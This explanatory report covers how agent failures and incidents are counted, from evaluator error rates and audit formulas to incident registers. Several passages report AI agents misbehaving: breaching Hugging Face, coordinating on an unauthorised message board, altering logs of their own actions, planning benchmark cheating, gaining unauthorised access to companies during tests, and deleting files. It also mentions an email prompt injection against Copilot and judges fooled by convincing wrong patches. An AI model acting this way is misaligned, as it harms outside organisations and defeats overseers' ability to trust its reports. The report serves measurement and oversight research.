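These problems support using rules. A rule gives the same verdict every time, whoever runs it, and anyone with the code can see what it accepts. Wang and colleagues consider rule-based checkers reliable by construction for the tasks they support, though developers have to write one for each task. Language models don't guarantee consistent verdicts, and the kappa of Rosset and colleagues' verifier varied from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical instructions. Someone comparing two versions of an agent needs to know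 that a change in the score did not come from a different reviewer or reading of the instructions.

A rule that wrongly rejects a valid file name will repeat the mistake in every run where an agent chooses that name. More runs will make the measured failure rate more precise but not more accurate. The mistake may also distort comparisons, because one agent may use the rejected name more often than another. Uneven errors like these reversed the order of two agents in AgentRewardBench.

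Inspecting a rule's code also has limited value, because a reader may not think of a valid answer that the rule leaves out. Experts missed such answers when they reviewed SWE-bench Verified before its release. A rule is itself a form of expert judgement, because a person decided what to accept before seeing the agent's work.

Researchers can make expert review easier to inspect by publishing the runs, instructions, original labels and reasons for later changes, as Im did. Others can then challenge a particular label as they would a line of code. Experts can also read a sample of runs to find faulty rules, which developers can correct and apply to all runs. This works best for task success, where reviewers mostly agree. For policy compliance, correcting a rule to match one person's labels could build that person's interpretation into the code, so researchers should first settle what the policy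 requires and report how much the reviewers' counts differ.

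## From scoring errors to failure counts

The gap between the recorded and real failure counts depends on two error rates: the share of real failures that the evaluator misses, and the share of real successes that it wrongly fails. Anyone who knows both can calculate the real failure rate from the recorded one. The calculation is unreliable when the evaluator barely distinguishes failures from successes, or when its error rates were measured on a different agent.

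### The recorded failure rate

Let f be the share of runs that really failed and q the share recorded as failed. The evaluator catches a share d of the real failures and wrongly fails a share a of the real successes. The caught failures then make up d·f of all runs and the false failures make up a·(1 − f), so

q = d·f + a·(1 − f)

The earlier example of 1,000 runs used the error rates of AgentRewardBench's rules. The rules marked 723 of the 750 real failures as failures, so d is 0.964. They also marked 110 of the 250 successes as failures, so a is 0.44. The recorded failure rate is 0.964 × 0.75 + 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.833, or 833 failures instead of 750.

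The recorded total is right only when there are as many missed failures as false failures. Here there were 83 more false failures than missed ones, so the recorded total was 83 too high.

Solving the equation for f gives

f = (q − a) / (d − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.833 − 0.44) / (0.964 − 0.44) = 0.75, the real failure rate.

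The denominator, d − a, measures how well the evaluator separates failures from successes. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that marks the same share of both groups as failures. At 0, the recorded rate contains no information about f, and the formula is undefined. When d − a is small but positive, the formula magnifies errors in the inputs. If d − a is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimate by ten points.

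The formula can also give impossible answers. Suppose an evaluator is thought to mark 10% of successful runs as failures, but it marked only 8% of all runs as failures. The estimated failure rate is then negative. Either chance produced an unusually low count, or the 10% does not apply to these runs. Replacing the negative estimate with zero would hide the problem.

A team with expert labels on a random sample of its runs can estimate f from those labels without any correction. Teams are therefore most tempted to use the correction when their labels come from somewhere else, such as an older version of the agent, but d and a may have changed since then.

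### Different failure counts for the same runs

The failure count for the τ2-bench runs depended heavily on the evaluator. Of the 2,160 runs, native scoring marked 1,007 (46.6%) as failures, while the GPT-4.1 mini judge marked 95 (4.4%). Based on the human labels, the real failure rate was about 43.2%, or roughly 930 runs.

The next table gives d and a for five evaluators, calculated from the error shares Im published. Those are shares of all runs, so the false passes have to be divided by 43.2% and the false failures by 56.8%. The recorded rates are also weighted estimates from the 120 labelled runs, so the rates for native scoring and the GPT-4.1 mini judge differ slightly from the full counts.

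| Evaluator | Recorded failure rate | Real failures caught (d) | Successes wrongly failed (a) | d − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 47.4% | 83.8% | 19.7% | 0.64 |
| Boundary evaluator | 23.5% | 50.0% | 3.3% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge, shortened transcripts | 5.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 43.3% | 69.7% | 23.2% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with policy | 85.2% | 100.0% | 73.9% | 0.26 |

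For native scoring, the correction works reasonably well. Applied to the 46.6% from the full set, it gives 42.0%, close to the human estimate.

The correction is useless for the GPT-4.1 mini judge. The judge marked 7.6% of the real failures and 3.2% of the real successes as failed, so its verdict is very weak evidence of whether a run succeeded. A change of one percentage point in its recorded failure rate changes the corrected rate by about 22 points. Its recorded rate was 5.1% on the labelled sample, which gives a corrected rate of 43%, and 4.4% on the full set of runs from the same collection, which gives about 27%.

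GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy misjudged about 26% of the runs, but it recorded nearly the right failure rate because its two kinds of error almost cancelled out. On an easier set of tasks with a real failure rate of 10%, the same error rates would produce a recorded rate of about 28%. A correct total on one set of runs is therefore not evidence that the evaluator will count correctly on another.

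### Inflation that varies between agents

The rules in AgentRewardBench overstated every agent's failure rate on WebArena, by about 4 to 24 percentage points depending on the agent. The first two columns below give failure rates calculated from the success rates published by Lù and colleagues. The last column gives the failure rates the rules would have recorded if their error rates had been the same for all four agents (d = 0.91 and a = 0.46, the averages on WebArena).

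| Agent | Failure rate: experts | Rules | Excess | Expected with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.9% | 69.2% | 24.3 points | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 74.4% | 16.7 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 70.5% | 3.8 points | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.6% | 81.6% | 4.0 points | 81.1% |

Most of the contrast between Claude and Llama arises even with equal error rates, because only a successful run can become a false failure and Claude had more than twice as many successes. Even an agent that completed every task would have a recorded failure rate of 46%, because the rules would wrongly mark that share of its runs as failures.

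Epidemiologists call errors non-differential when the error rates are the same for every group being compared. For two agents, the difference in recorded failure rates is then

q₂ − q₁ = (d − a)(f₂ − f₁)

As long as d − a is positive, the recorded difference has the right direction but is too small. On WebArena, experts found that Llama's failure rate was 33 points higher than Claude's. Since d − a averages 0.45 there, rule-based scoring should show a gap of about 15 points, and it showed 12.

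Errors are differential when d or a depends on the agent. The recorded difference then has extra terms:

q₂ − q₁ = (d₁ − a₁)(f₂ − f₁) + (d₂ − d₁)f₂ + (a₂ − a₁)(1 − f₂)

The last two terms can have either sign, and they don't shrink when the agents are close in ability. For two similar agents, they can exceed the real difference and reverse the ranking. This is why the rules ranked GPT-4o below Qwen2.5-VL on WebArena. Equal error rates would have reduced GPT-4o's 9-point lead to 4 points, but the rules put it 4 points behind. The percentages imply only about 78 runs per agent, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

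The same applies to comparisons over time. If a company changes its model, prompt or tools, its evaluator may catch a different share of failures, and the recorded failure rate may then change even if the real rate stays the same.

### Judges that miss more failures by stronger agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (September 2026) examined how much error rates change between versions. It used published patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified problems from 35 agents, all running on the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The same three LLM judges (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol), with unchanged instructions, read every problem and patch without seeing the test results. Those test results served as the reference labels.

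The judges accepted many patches that had failed the tests. For the median agent, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of these patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. Gemini's rate ranged from 7.5% to 95% across agents.

Stronger agents' failures were harder to catch. On the same problems, the judges accepted wrong patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than wrong patches from the other half. The pattern also appeared among eight agents built on another scaffold, OpenHands, although these attempted the same 250 problems. When better agents write more convincing wrong patches, a judge's failure count drops faster than the real number of failures.

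This affected comparisons between versions. The study selected 20 pairs of older and newer versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. On average, the judges overstated the newer version's improvement by 2.8 points. In one pair, a new scaffold version and a higher-effort setting for Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the test-based success rate by −0.4 points (95% interval −5.2 to 4.4). GPT-5 mini's scores showed an improvement of 8.0 points, and GPT-6 Sol's showed an improvement of 9.6 points.

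A judge that applies a different standard from the reference can also reverse a ranking. In the study, GPT-6 Sol judged conversations by two older agents on τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's according to the database check, but 17.8 points higher according to the judge. The retailer's policy forbids agents to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. All of Claude's conversations contained such turns, while only 43% of GPT-4o's successful ones did. The judge cited this rule in nearly a third of its rejections of successful Claude conversations, but the database check doesn't test for it. GPT-6 Sol may have been right that Claude broke the policy, in which case its failure count includes policy violations as well as failed tasks.

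### Reusing old error rates

A team might label the old version's runs, calculate d and a, and use them to correct the new version's failure rate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested this on the same 60 comparisons. Without correction, the judges' estimate of the change between versions was wrong by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting with d and a from the old version raised that average to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons.

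The formula explains why. If the old version's rates are d₁ and a₁ and the new version's are d₂ and a₂, the corrected failure rate for the new version is wrong by

[(d₂ − d₁)f₂ + (a₂ − a₁)(1 − f₂)] / (d₁ − a₁)

The numerator is the effect of the change in error rates, and dividing it by d − a, which is below 1, enlarges it. On these version pairs, the judges' median values of d − a were between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied the effect by roughly three to five.

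An invented example shows how a correction can do harm. An old version fails 50% of its runs, and a judge with d = 0.6 and a = 0.2 records a 40% failure rate. The new version fails 40% of its runs, but its failures are more convincing, so d drops to 0.5.

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure rate | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Recorded by the judge | 40% | 32% | −8 points |
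| Corrected with the old error rates | 50% | 30% | −20 points |

The uncorrected change is off by only 2 points because two of the judge's errors partly cancel. The judge is poor at telling failed runs from successful ones, which makes the improvement look smaller, and it misses the newer mistakes, which makes the improvement look larger. The correction removes the first error but enlarges the second, so the corrected change is off by 10 points.

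Changing error rates explain only part of the increase from 3.8 to 19.5 points, because the correction also magnifies sampling noise. In simulations where the judge's error rates for each task did not depend on the agent, the error still grew by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase also depends on the judge. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on an incomplete set of the same patches. On AgentRewardBench, where expert labels were the reference, the average error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

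The main weakness of the SWE-bench results is that the reference labels come from the benchmark's own flawed tests. GPT-5.5 reviewed 175 patches that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, and it disagreed with the tests on 23.4%. These disagreements were no more common for stronger agents, so wrong labels do not seem to explain the main pattern. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human reviewed the patches.

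### Counting rare events

False alarms are a much bigger problem when the event is rare. Suppose a company screens 100,000 runs for harmful actions, and 100 of them are true incidents. Its detector catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs.

| | True incidents | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
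| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector classifies about 99% of the runs correctly, but its count is almost 11 times the true count, and only 8.3% of its flags are correct. The GPT-4o judge's side-effect flags in AgentRewardBench were about as unreliable.

The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the 100 incidents if the company knows that the false-alarm rate is exactly 1%. An estimate of 0.9% gives a corrected count of 212, and an estimate of 1.1% gives a negative count. To measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 points, the company would need to label about 38,000 harmless runs.

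Real events can be just as rare. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on the work of investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. No task called for deleting files, but agents deleted them in 36 of 30,720 runs, or 0.12%. The study also used an LLM judge to check the agents' work against particular criteria. The judge wrongly accepted 1.3% of the criteria that experts had marked as unmet.

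That judge did not look for deletions, so the 1.3% is only an example of a low error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.3% of the runs without deletions would raise about 400 false alarms, compared with 36 real cases. The false alarms would also make the agents look more alike. GPT-5.2 deleted files in 21 of its 3,840 runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Even if the detector caught every deletion, it would flag about 71 of GPT-5.2's runs and 50 of Claude's, so GPT-5.2 would appear to delete files only 1.4 times as often as Claude.

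Rare events are easier to count when the system records them directly. A file deletion or a payment can leave a log entry that rule-based code can find with few false alarms. A person must still decide whether the action was allowed, but only in the runs that contain such an entry.

When no such record exists, the company can review every flag. In the invented example, reading all 1,089 flagged runs would remove the false alarms and leave 90 confirmed incidents, if the reviewers make no mistakes. Finding the 10 missed incidents is harder. If reviewers read a random sample of n unflagged runs and find no incidents, the true rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as about 3/n (a one-sided 95% limit). With a sample of 1,000, almost 300 incidents could still have been missed. Ruling out more than 10 would take a sample of about 30,000 with no incidents. Reviewers can use their time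 better by reading more of the unflagged runs in which the agent had the means to cause harm, such as access to payments.

### Estimating a failure count from an audit

For more common failures, an audit can estimate the real rate without the Rogan–Gladen correction. Reviewers draw one random sample from the recorded failures and another from the recorded passes. Let W_F and W_P be the shares of all runs recorded as failures and passes. If reviewers find real failures in a share r_F of the first sample and a share r_P of the second, the estimate is

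f = W_F·r_F + W_P·r_P

The formula doesn't divide by d − a, so a poor evaluator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Reviewing only the recorded failures amounts to assuming r_P is zero.

Suppose that reviewers read 100 runs from each group in the example with 833 recorded failures.

| Group | Runs | Reviewed | Judged failures | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
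| Recorded failures | 833 | 100 | 87 | 725 |
| Recorded passes | 167 | 100 | 16 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 103 | 751 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.833 × 0.87 + 0.167 × 0.16 = 75.1%. The weights are needed because the audit deliberately oversampled passes. Reviewers judged 103 of the 200 audited runs to be failures, but that unweighted rate of 51.5% is far too low.

With n_F and n_P runs reviewed in the two groups, the standard error is approximately

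√[ W_F²·r_F(1 − r_F)/n_F + W_P²·r_P(1 − r_P)/n_P ]

The standard error here is 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 69.5% to 80.8%, or 695 to 808 failures. The recorded total of 833 is above that interval.

The best way to divide the reviewers' time depends on what the audit needs to estimate. For the overall failure rate, reading about 164 recorded failures and 36 recorded passes would narrow the margin from 5.6 to 4.7 points. A simple random sample of 200 runs would have a margin of about 6 points, so the gain from stratifying is modest. If auditors also need to estimate the false-pass rate itself, 36 passes are too few. They may also want separate groups for each agent or type of task, weighted in the same way.

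Intervals must also account for repeated attempts at the same task. Im's 540 runs without safeguards came from 90 tasks, and 11.1% of the runs made forbidden changes. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 8.5% to 13.8%. Im resampled whole tasks instead and got 6.1% to 16.5%. Neither interval covers disagreement about what counts as a failure, so auditors should also calculate the rate from each reviewer's original labels.

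Each new version of the agent needs its own labels, because the old values of r_F and r_P may no longer apply. To compare two versions, reviewers should label both versions' runs on the same randomly chosen tasks and calculate the difference for each task. This removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

An LLM judge can make such a comparison slightly more precise. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* recommends PPI++, which combines the judge's verdicts on all tasks with reference labels on the sampled ones, and gives the verdicts less weight when they are less useful. With 80 labelled tasks on SWE-bench Verified, PPI++ reduced the average width of the 95% interval from 14.9 to 14.2 points. An interval based on the judge alone missed the true difference in 20% of the comparisons, whereas a 95% interval should miss it in only 5%.

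Detecting a small improvement requires reviewers to label many tasks. The study considers two versions of an agent whose success rates differ by 5 points and whose outcomes differ on a quarter of the tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a pool of 300 tasks, reviewers would have to label both versions on about 217 of them, or 202 with help from a judge as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench. To show that the difference would also hold for future tasks of the same kind, they would need about 778 tasks without the judge or 613 with it, both more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

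## Counts from incident investigations and registers

A benchmark's developers fix the number of runs and define success before an agent starts work. With incidents, someone must instead notice an event, decide whether it qualifies as an incident, and choose what counts as a single incident. An incident count can be wrong because nobody noticed some of the events (a detection error) or because reviewers mislabelled events they did find (a classification error). It can also be wrong because the total includes one event several times or combines several events into one (a counting-unit error).

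All of these errors can go unnoticed in a published total. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in a year and 40 come to light. Reviewers wrongly exclude 5 of the 40, wrongly include 9 harmless events, and enter 6 incidents twice under different names. The published total is 50. If agents cause 100 incidents again the following year but 80 come to light, the total will rise sharply.

### The breach of Hugging Face

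In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. The size of the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) depends on the unit:

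| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 1 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |
| Agents that used an unauthorised message board | about 1,200 |
| Messages and files on the board | over 70,000 |
| Data entries that made up those messages and files | about 1.2 million |

An incident register would probably list one event. The 700 agents are closest to what a benchmark counts, because each agent corresponds to one run. The 70,000 messages and files include requests for help and discussion of other projects, so they are not a count of harmful acts. There are even more entries because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, which the investigators had to reassemble.

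The 700 participants also influenced one another, so they are much weaker evidence about how a single agent behaves than 700 independent decisions would be. According to the version of the report published by Redwood Research (2026), 533 agents were active on the board during the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

Someone also has to choose when the event starts and ends. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report also describes unexpected communication between agents in May, an outage the agents caused in early July, and activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure. Someone could count all of this as one long incident or as four.

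### Runs, actions and organisations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller case the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI catalogued 19 such actions but declared only one security incident, stating that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent.

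Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Comparing the two models by actions would make the gap between them look larger than comparing them by runs. Neither comparison reliably estimates how the models would behave elsewhere, partly because some agents found and reused accounts and files that others had left behind.

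Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) defines incidents by the organisation affected, and reports three because Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, and four of the six affected the same organisation, according to Anthropic's findings as quoted on the blog of software developer Willison (2026). Counting affected computers would give a different total, because software released in one run reached 15 real systems, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*.

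The share of runs involved was 8.2% at AISI and 0.004% at Anthropic, an almost 2,000-fold difference. Much of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. AISI included unsuccessful attempts against real targets, while Anthropic's three incidents were all successful breaches. AISI describes the most serious attempts as unsuccessful, so its count might be zero under Anthropic's definition. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, whereas Anthropic's total covers every reviewed run in which Claude could have reached the internet.

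The Hugging Face case has no clear attack rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total. The attackers made up more than half of the roughly 1,300 runs that METR and Redwood studied, but OpenAI had selected those runs because they contained signs of the attack or of the message board.

### How the cases came to light

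AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all of them. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour earlier. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its old test records. The earliest incidents Anthropic found dated from April. According to PBS, two of the three affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Without Anthropic's search, these breaches might never have entered a public register.

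A chart based on disclosure dates would therefore show a sudden rise in July, although some of the events happened months earlier. Later discoveries can also change the total. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The July review had counted three, and it either missed the fourth or did not cover it.

One event can also be disclosed more than once. AISI told OpenAI about its case on 3 August, and OpenAI published its own account. Someone who counted disclosures would record this one event as two incidents.

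### What software searched and what people read

AISI had only 122 runs, so it could combine automated scanning of the transcripts with manual analysis by experts. Reading Anthropic's 141,006 runs at five minutes each would take one person about 11,750 hours. A review of that size has to rely on software to select the runs that people examine, so the count leaves out any incident the software does not flag.

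In one incident investigation, OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood about 285 transcripts that contained known signs of an intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a text search for the address of a message board. That search would miss an agent that took part through another channel.

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators sampled 100 random messages from the board and looked for the run that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the vast majority of the agents involved. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the same software system. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

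The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). They gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. In one case, an agent summarised a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the summary, suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem. LLM judges that read ordinary benchmark runs made similar mistakes.

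Some agents had altered the record of their own actions, mostly in small tests. An automated search found this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but it missed several cases that the investigators already knew about, so 96 is a minimum. Reviewers who compare a run's final state with the agent's claims can usually trust the log of its actions, but here they could not assume the log was accurate.

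AISI found it harder to establish its agents' motives than their actions. It could not determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. This uncertainty affects any register that classifies incidents by intent rather than recording only what happened.

Broken tasks contributed to both cases. Many of the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task's scope to succeed. Some AISI agents did the same with correct instructions, so faulty prompts do not explain all of these runs. On a benchmark, a broken task produces a misleading failure, but an agent with internet access may keep looking for a way to pass.

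The agents at OpenAI had worked out how to produce the benchmark's expected answers without solving the tasks, but they did not submit them because they believed the scorer would check their method. METR believes OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the scorer would have counted those answers as passes and not exposed the cheating.

### A register of agent incidents

Registers collect events from many organisations, but they depend on what those organisations and the press make public. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and news reports, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

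Each record covers one event, campaign or vulnerability, however many victims or news reports it has. This keeps heavy press coverage from inflating the total. It also means a breach involving hundreds of agents can count the same as an agent deleting one company's database.

The main analysis uses only the 336 of 487 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. This excludes, for example, cases where a person acted on an AI system's bad advice. The narrower definition lowers the share of records in which someone suffered real harm from 38% (184 of 487) to 24% (81 of 336), partly because it leaves out 44 records about autonomous machines without generative AI, 43 of which involved harm.

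Neither percentage is the probability that an agent incident causes harm. It mainly depends on how the events became public:

| Route to disclosure | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

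Researchers publish vulnerabilities so that companies can fix them before anyone comes to harm. If they publish more, the share of records with real harm falls, even if agents cause as much damage as before. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without that website, the share rises from 24% to 31%.

The route to disclosure also distorts comparisons between kinds of agent. In the main analysis, 8% of the records about assistants involved harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous systems. This gap is weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous than it appears, because most of the assistant records are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, while more than half of those about fully autonomous systems are attacks or failures in real use. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of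 disclosure routes, the rates were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. The adjustment relied on very small groups, so it does not prove that autonomy makes no difference.

Classification adds further uncertainty. For 113 records, Kumar and colleagues marked as debatable whether the agent had acted, a person had acted on its output, or someone had attacked the system. Depending on how those records are classified, the share of harmful records among cases where the agent acted could be from 27% to 42%.

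A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels. This check could catch mistakes but could not measure how often two reviewers would agree independently, and Kumar and colleagues do not report such a measure. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people perceive the problem.

### Two databases with little overlap

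Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used two general databases of AI incidents, both based on public reports. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC) had 2,249 records, and the AI Incident Database had 1,505. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, they found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database. These were 30 different incidents, and only six were in both databases.

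Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers caught in each round and m is the number caught both times, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here the estimate would be 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents. But the formula assumes that the two databases find incidents independently. Both rely on published reports, so a widely covered incident is likely to appear in both and an unreported one in neither, which makes the estimate too low. Differences in how the databases title the same incident could raise it. As Kumar and colleagues point out about their own sources, overlap between reports cannot show how many events nobody disclosed.

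To build a larger collection, Wang, Xiao and colleagues searched both databases for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records. They removed 29 duplicates and read the linked reports for the other 950. They excluded 135 because the system was not an agent, 52 because it had not caused a real failure or harm, and 68 because the problem did not arise between the agent and people, which left 695 incidents.

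Two of the researchers independently screened 50 of the 950 candidates and reached a kappa of 0.85, much higher than the values for policy violations in agent runs. That agreement applies only to records the search found. To look for missed incidents, they sampled 280 of the 2,775 records outside the search results and found 23 that should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents (95% interval roughly 150 to 330), and a complete search would have found around 920 instead of 695.

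Some duplicates may also remain. If the databases overlapped as much across the whole collection as they did for incidents with "agent" in the title, the 979 records would have included about 160 duplicates, not 29. The incidents with "agent" in the title are a small and perhaps unusual group, so the gap does not prove an error.

The total also reflects a broad definition of an agent. In 453 of the 695 incidents, a person was involved in each step, as in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. The other 242 involved systems that worked more independently, and this smaller count is the better one if "agent" means software that acts largely on its own. METR keeps a much shorter list, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes as 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test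 environments or faked results.

### Experts and models classifying the same incidents

Once an event is in a register, someone has to assess how serious it was. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers on 10 incidents.

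The experts read the reports independently, without looking for other information. For each incident, they rated the severity of 10 kinds of harm on an ordered scale, assigned a risk level based on the EU's AI Act, and classified the cause and the type of risk. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a shared label, which served as the reference for the models.

For severity and EU risk level, MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. The weighted version penalises each one by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 costs nine times as much as one between 2 and 3:

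κ = 1 − (total penalty observed / total penalty expected by chance)

The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on EU risk level. Agreement on severity was about as low as agreement on policy compliance in Im's study, though the two kinds of kappa are not directly comparable. People who read the same report can therefore count quite different numbers of severe incidents, even when they agree on the total number of incidents.

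With the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on severity, cause and broad type of risk. The models were weakest on the EU risk level, where four of the eight had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the experts' shared labels less often than expected by chance.

MIT then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations, particularly where the models disagreed with the experts, and suggest changes to the instructions. It proposed five clarifications, which MIT tested separately and then together. With the combined instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five classifications.

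This result is weak evidence of how well the model would classify other incidents. MIT used the same 10 incidents to find the errors, revise the instructions and choose the best version, so the improvement may partly reflect the details of those cases. With only 10 incidents, one changed label moves the rate of exact agreement by 10 percentage points. MIT acknowledges these limits and plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing.

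"Matching the experts" is also an easier standard than it seems. The human figure is the agreement between two people's independent ratings, while the model's figure is its agreement with labels the experts had settled on together. Suppose two experts choose the same category for 6 of 10 incidents and settle each of the other 4 in favour of one of them. On average, each expert will agree with the shared labels on 8 incidents. A model that agrees with those labels on 7 would beat the human figure of 6 but do worse than the average expert measured the same way. A fairer comparison would use new experts who took no part in settling the labels.

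Across all the models and instructions tested, 43% of the wrong EU risk levels were too high and 57% were too low. Some of these errors could cancel out in a register's totals, but someone who used the labels to select high-risk cases for investigation would still miss some and waste time on cases that weren't high-risk.

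## What reporting rules ask to be counted

Register operators can choose their own definition of an incident, but some laws require companies to report certain events to a government. None of the main legal definitions covers an agent that merely fails a task. Most of them depend on harm, which a task score does not measure, so a company cannot use its agents' failure rates to work out how many reports it must file.

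### Incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed definitions of AI incidents that governments can adapt. Experts and officials deliberated over them for more than 18 months, according to the OECD article *Name it to tame it*. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates actual harm from potential harm.

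An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The definition covers harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and related laws, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, so near misses count as hazards.

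Minor events can qualify as incidents because "harm to property" includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. A "serious AI incident" requires a death or another serious harm, but Perset and Aranda note that several small incidents can add up to a serious one. Harm during development also counts, so an incident can happen in a test. The definitions don't require anyone to report anything.

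Researchers can still classify the same event differently. In 2025, security researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this an incident. Kumar and colleagues recorded it as a demonstration because they found no documented harm to customers, which would make it a hazard in the OECD's terms. They did record real harm when a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database.

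### Serious incidents in the European Union

The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident follows the one then proposed for the EU's AI Act. Article 3 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses and malfunctions without such an outcome do not qualify.

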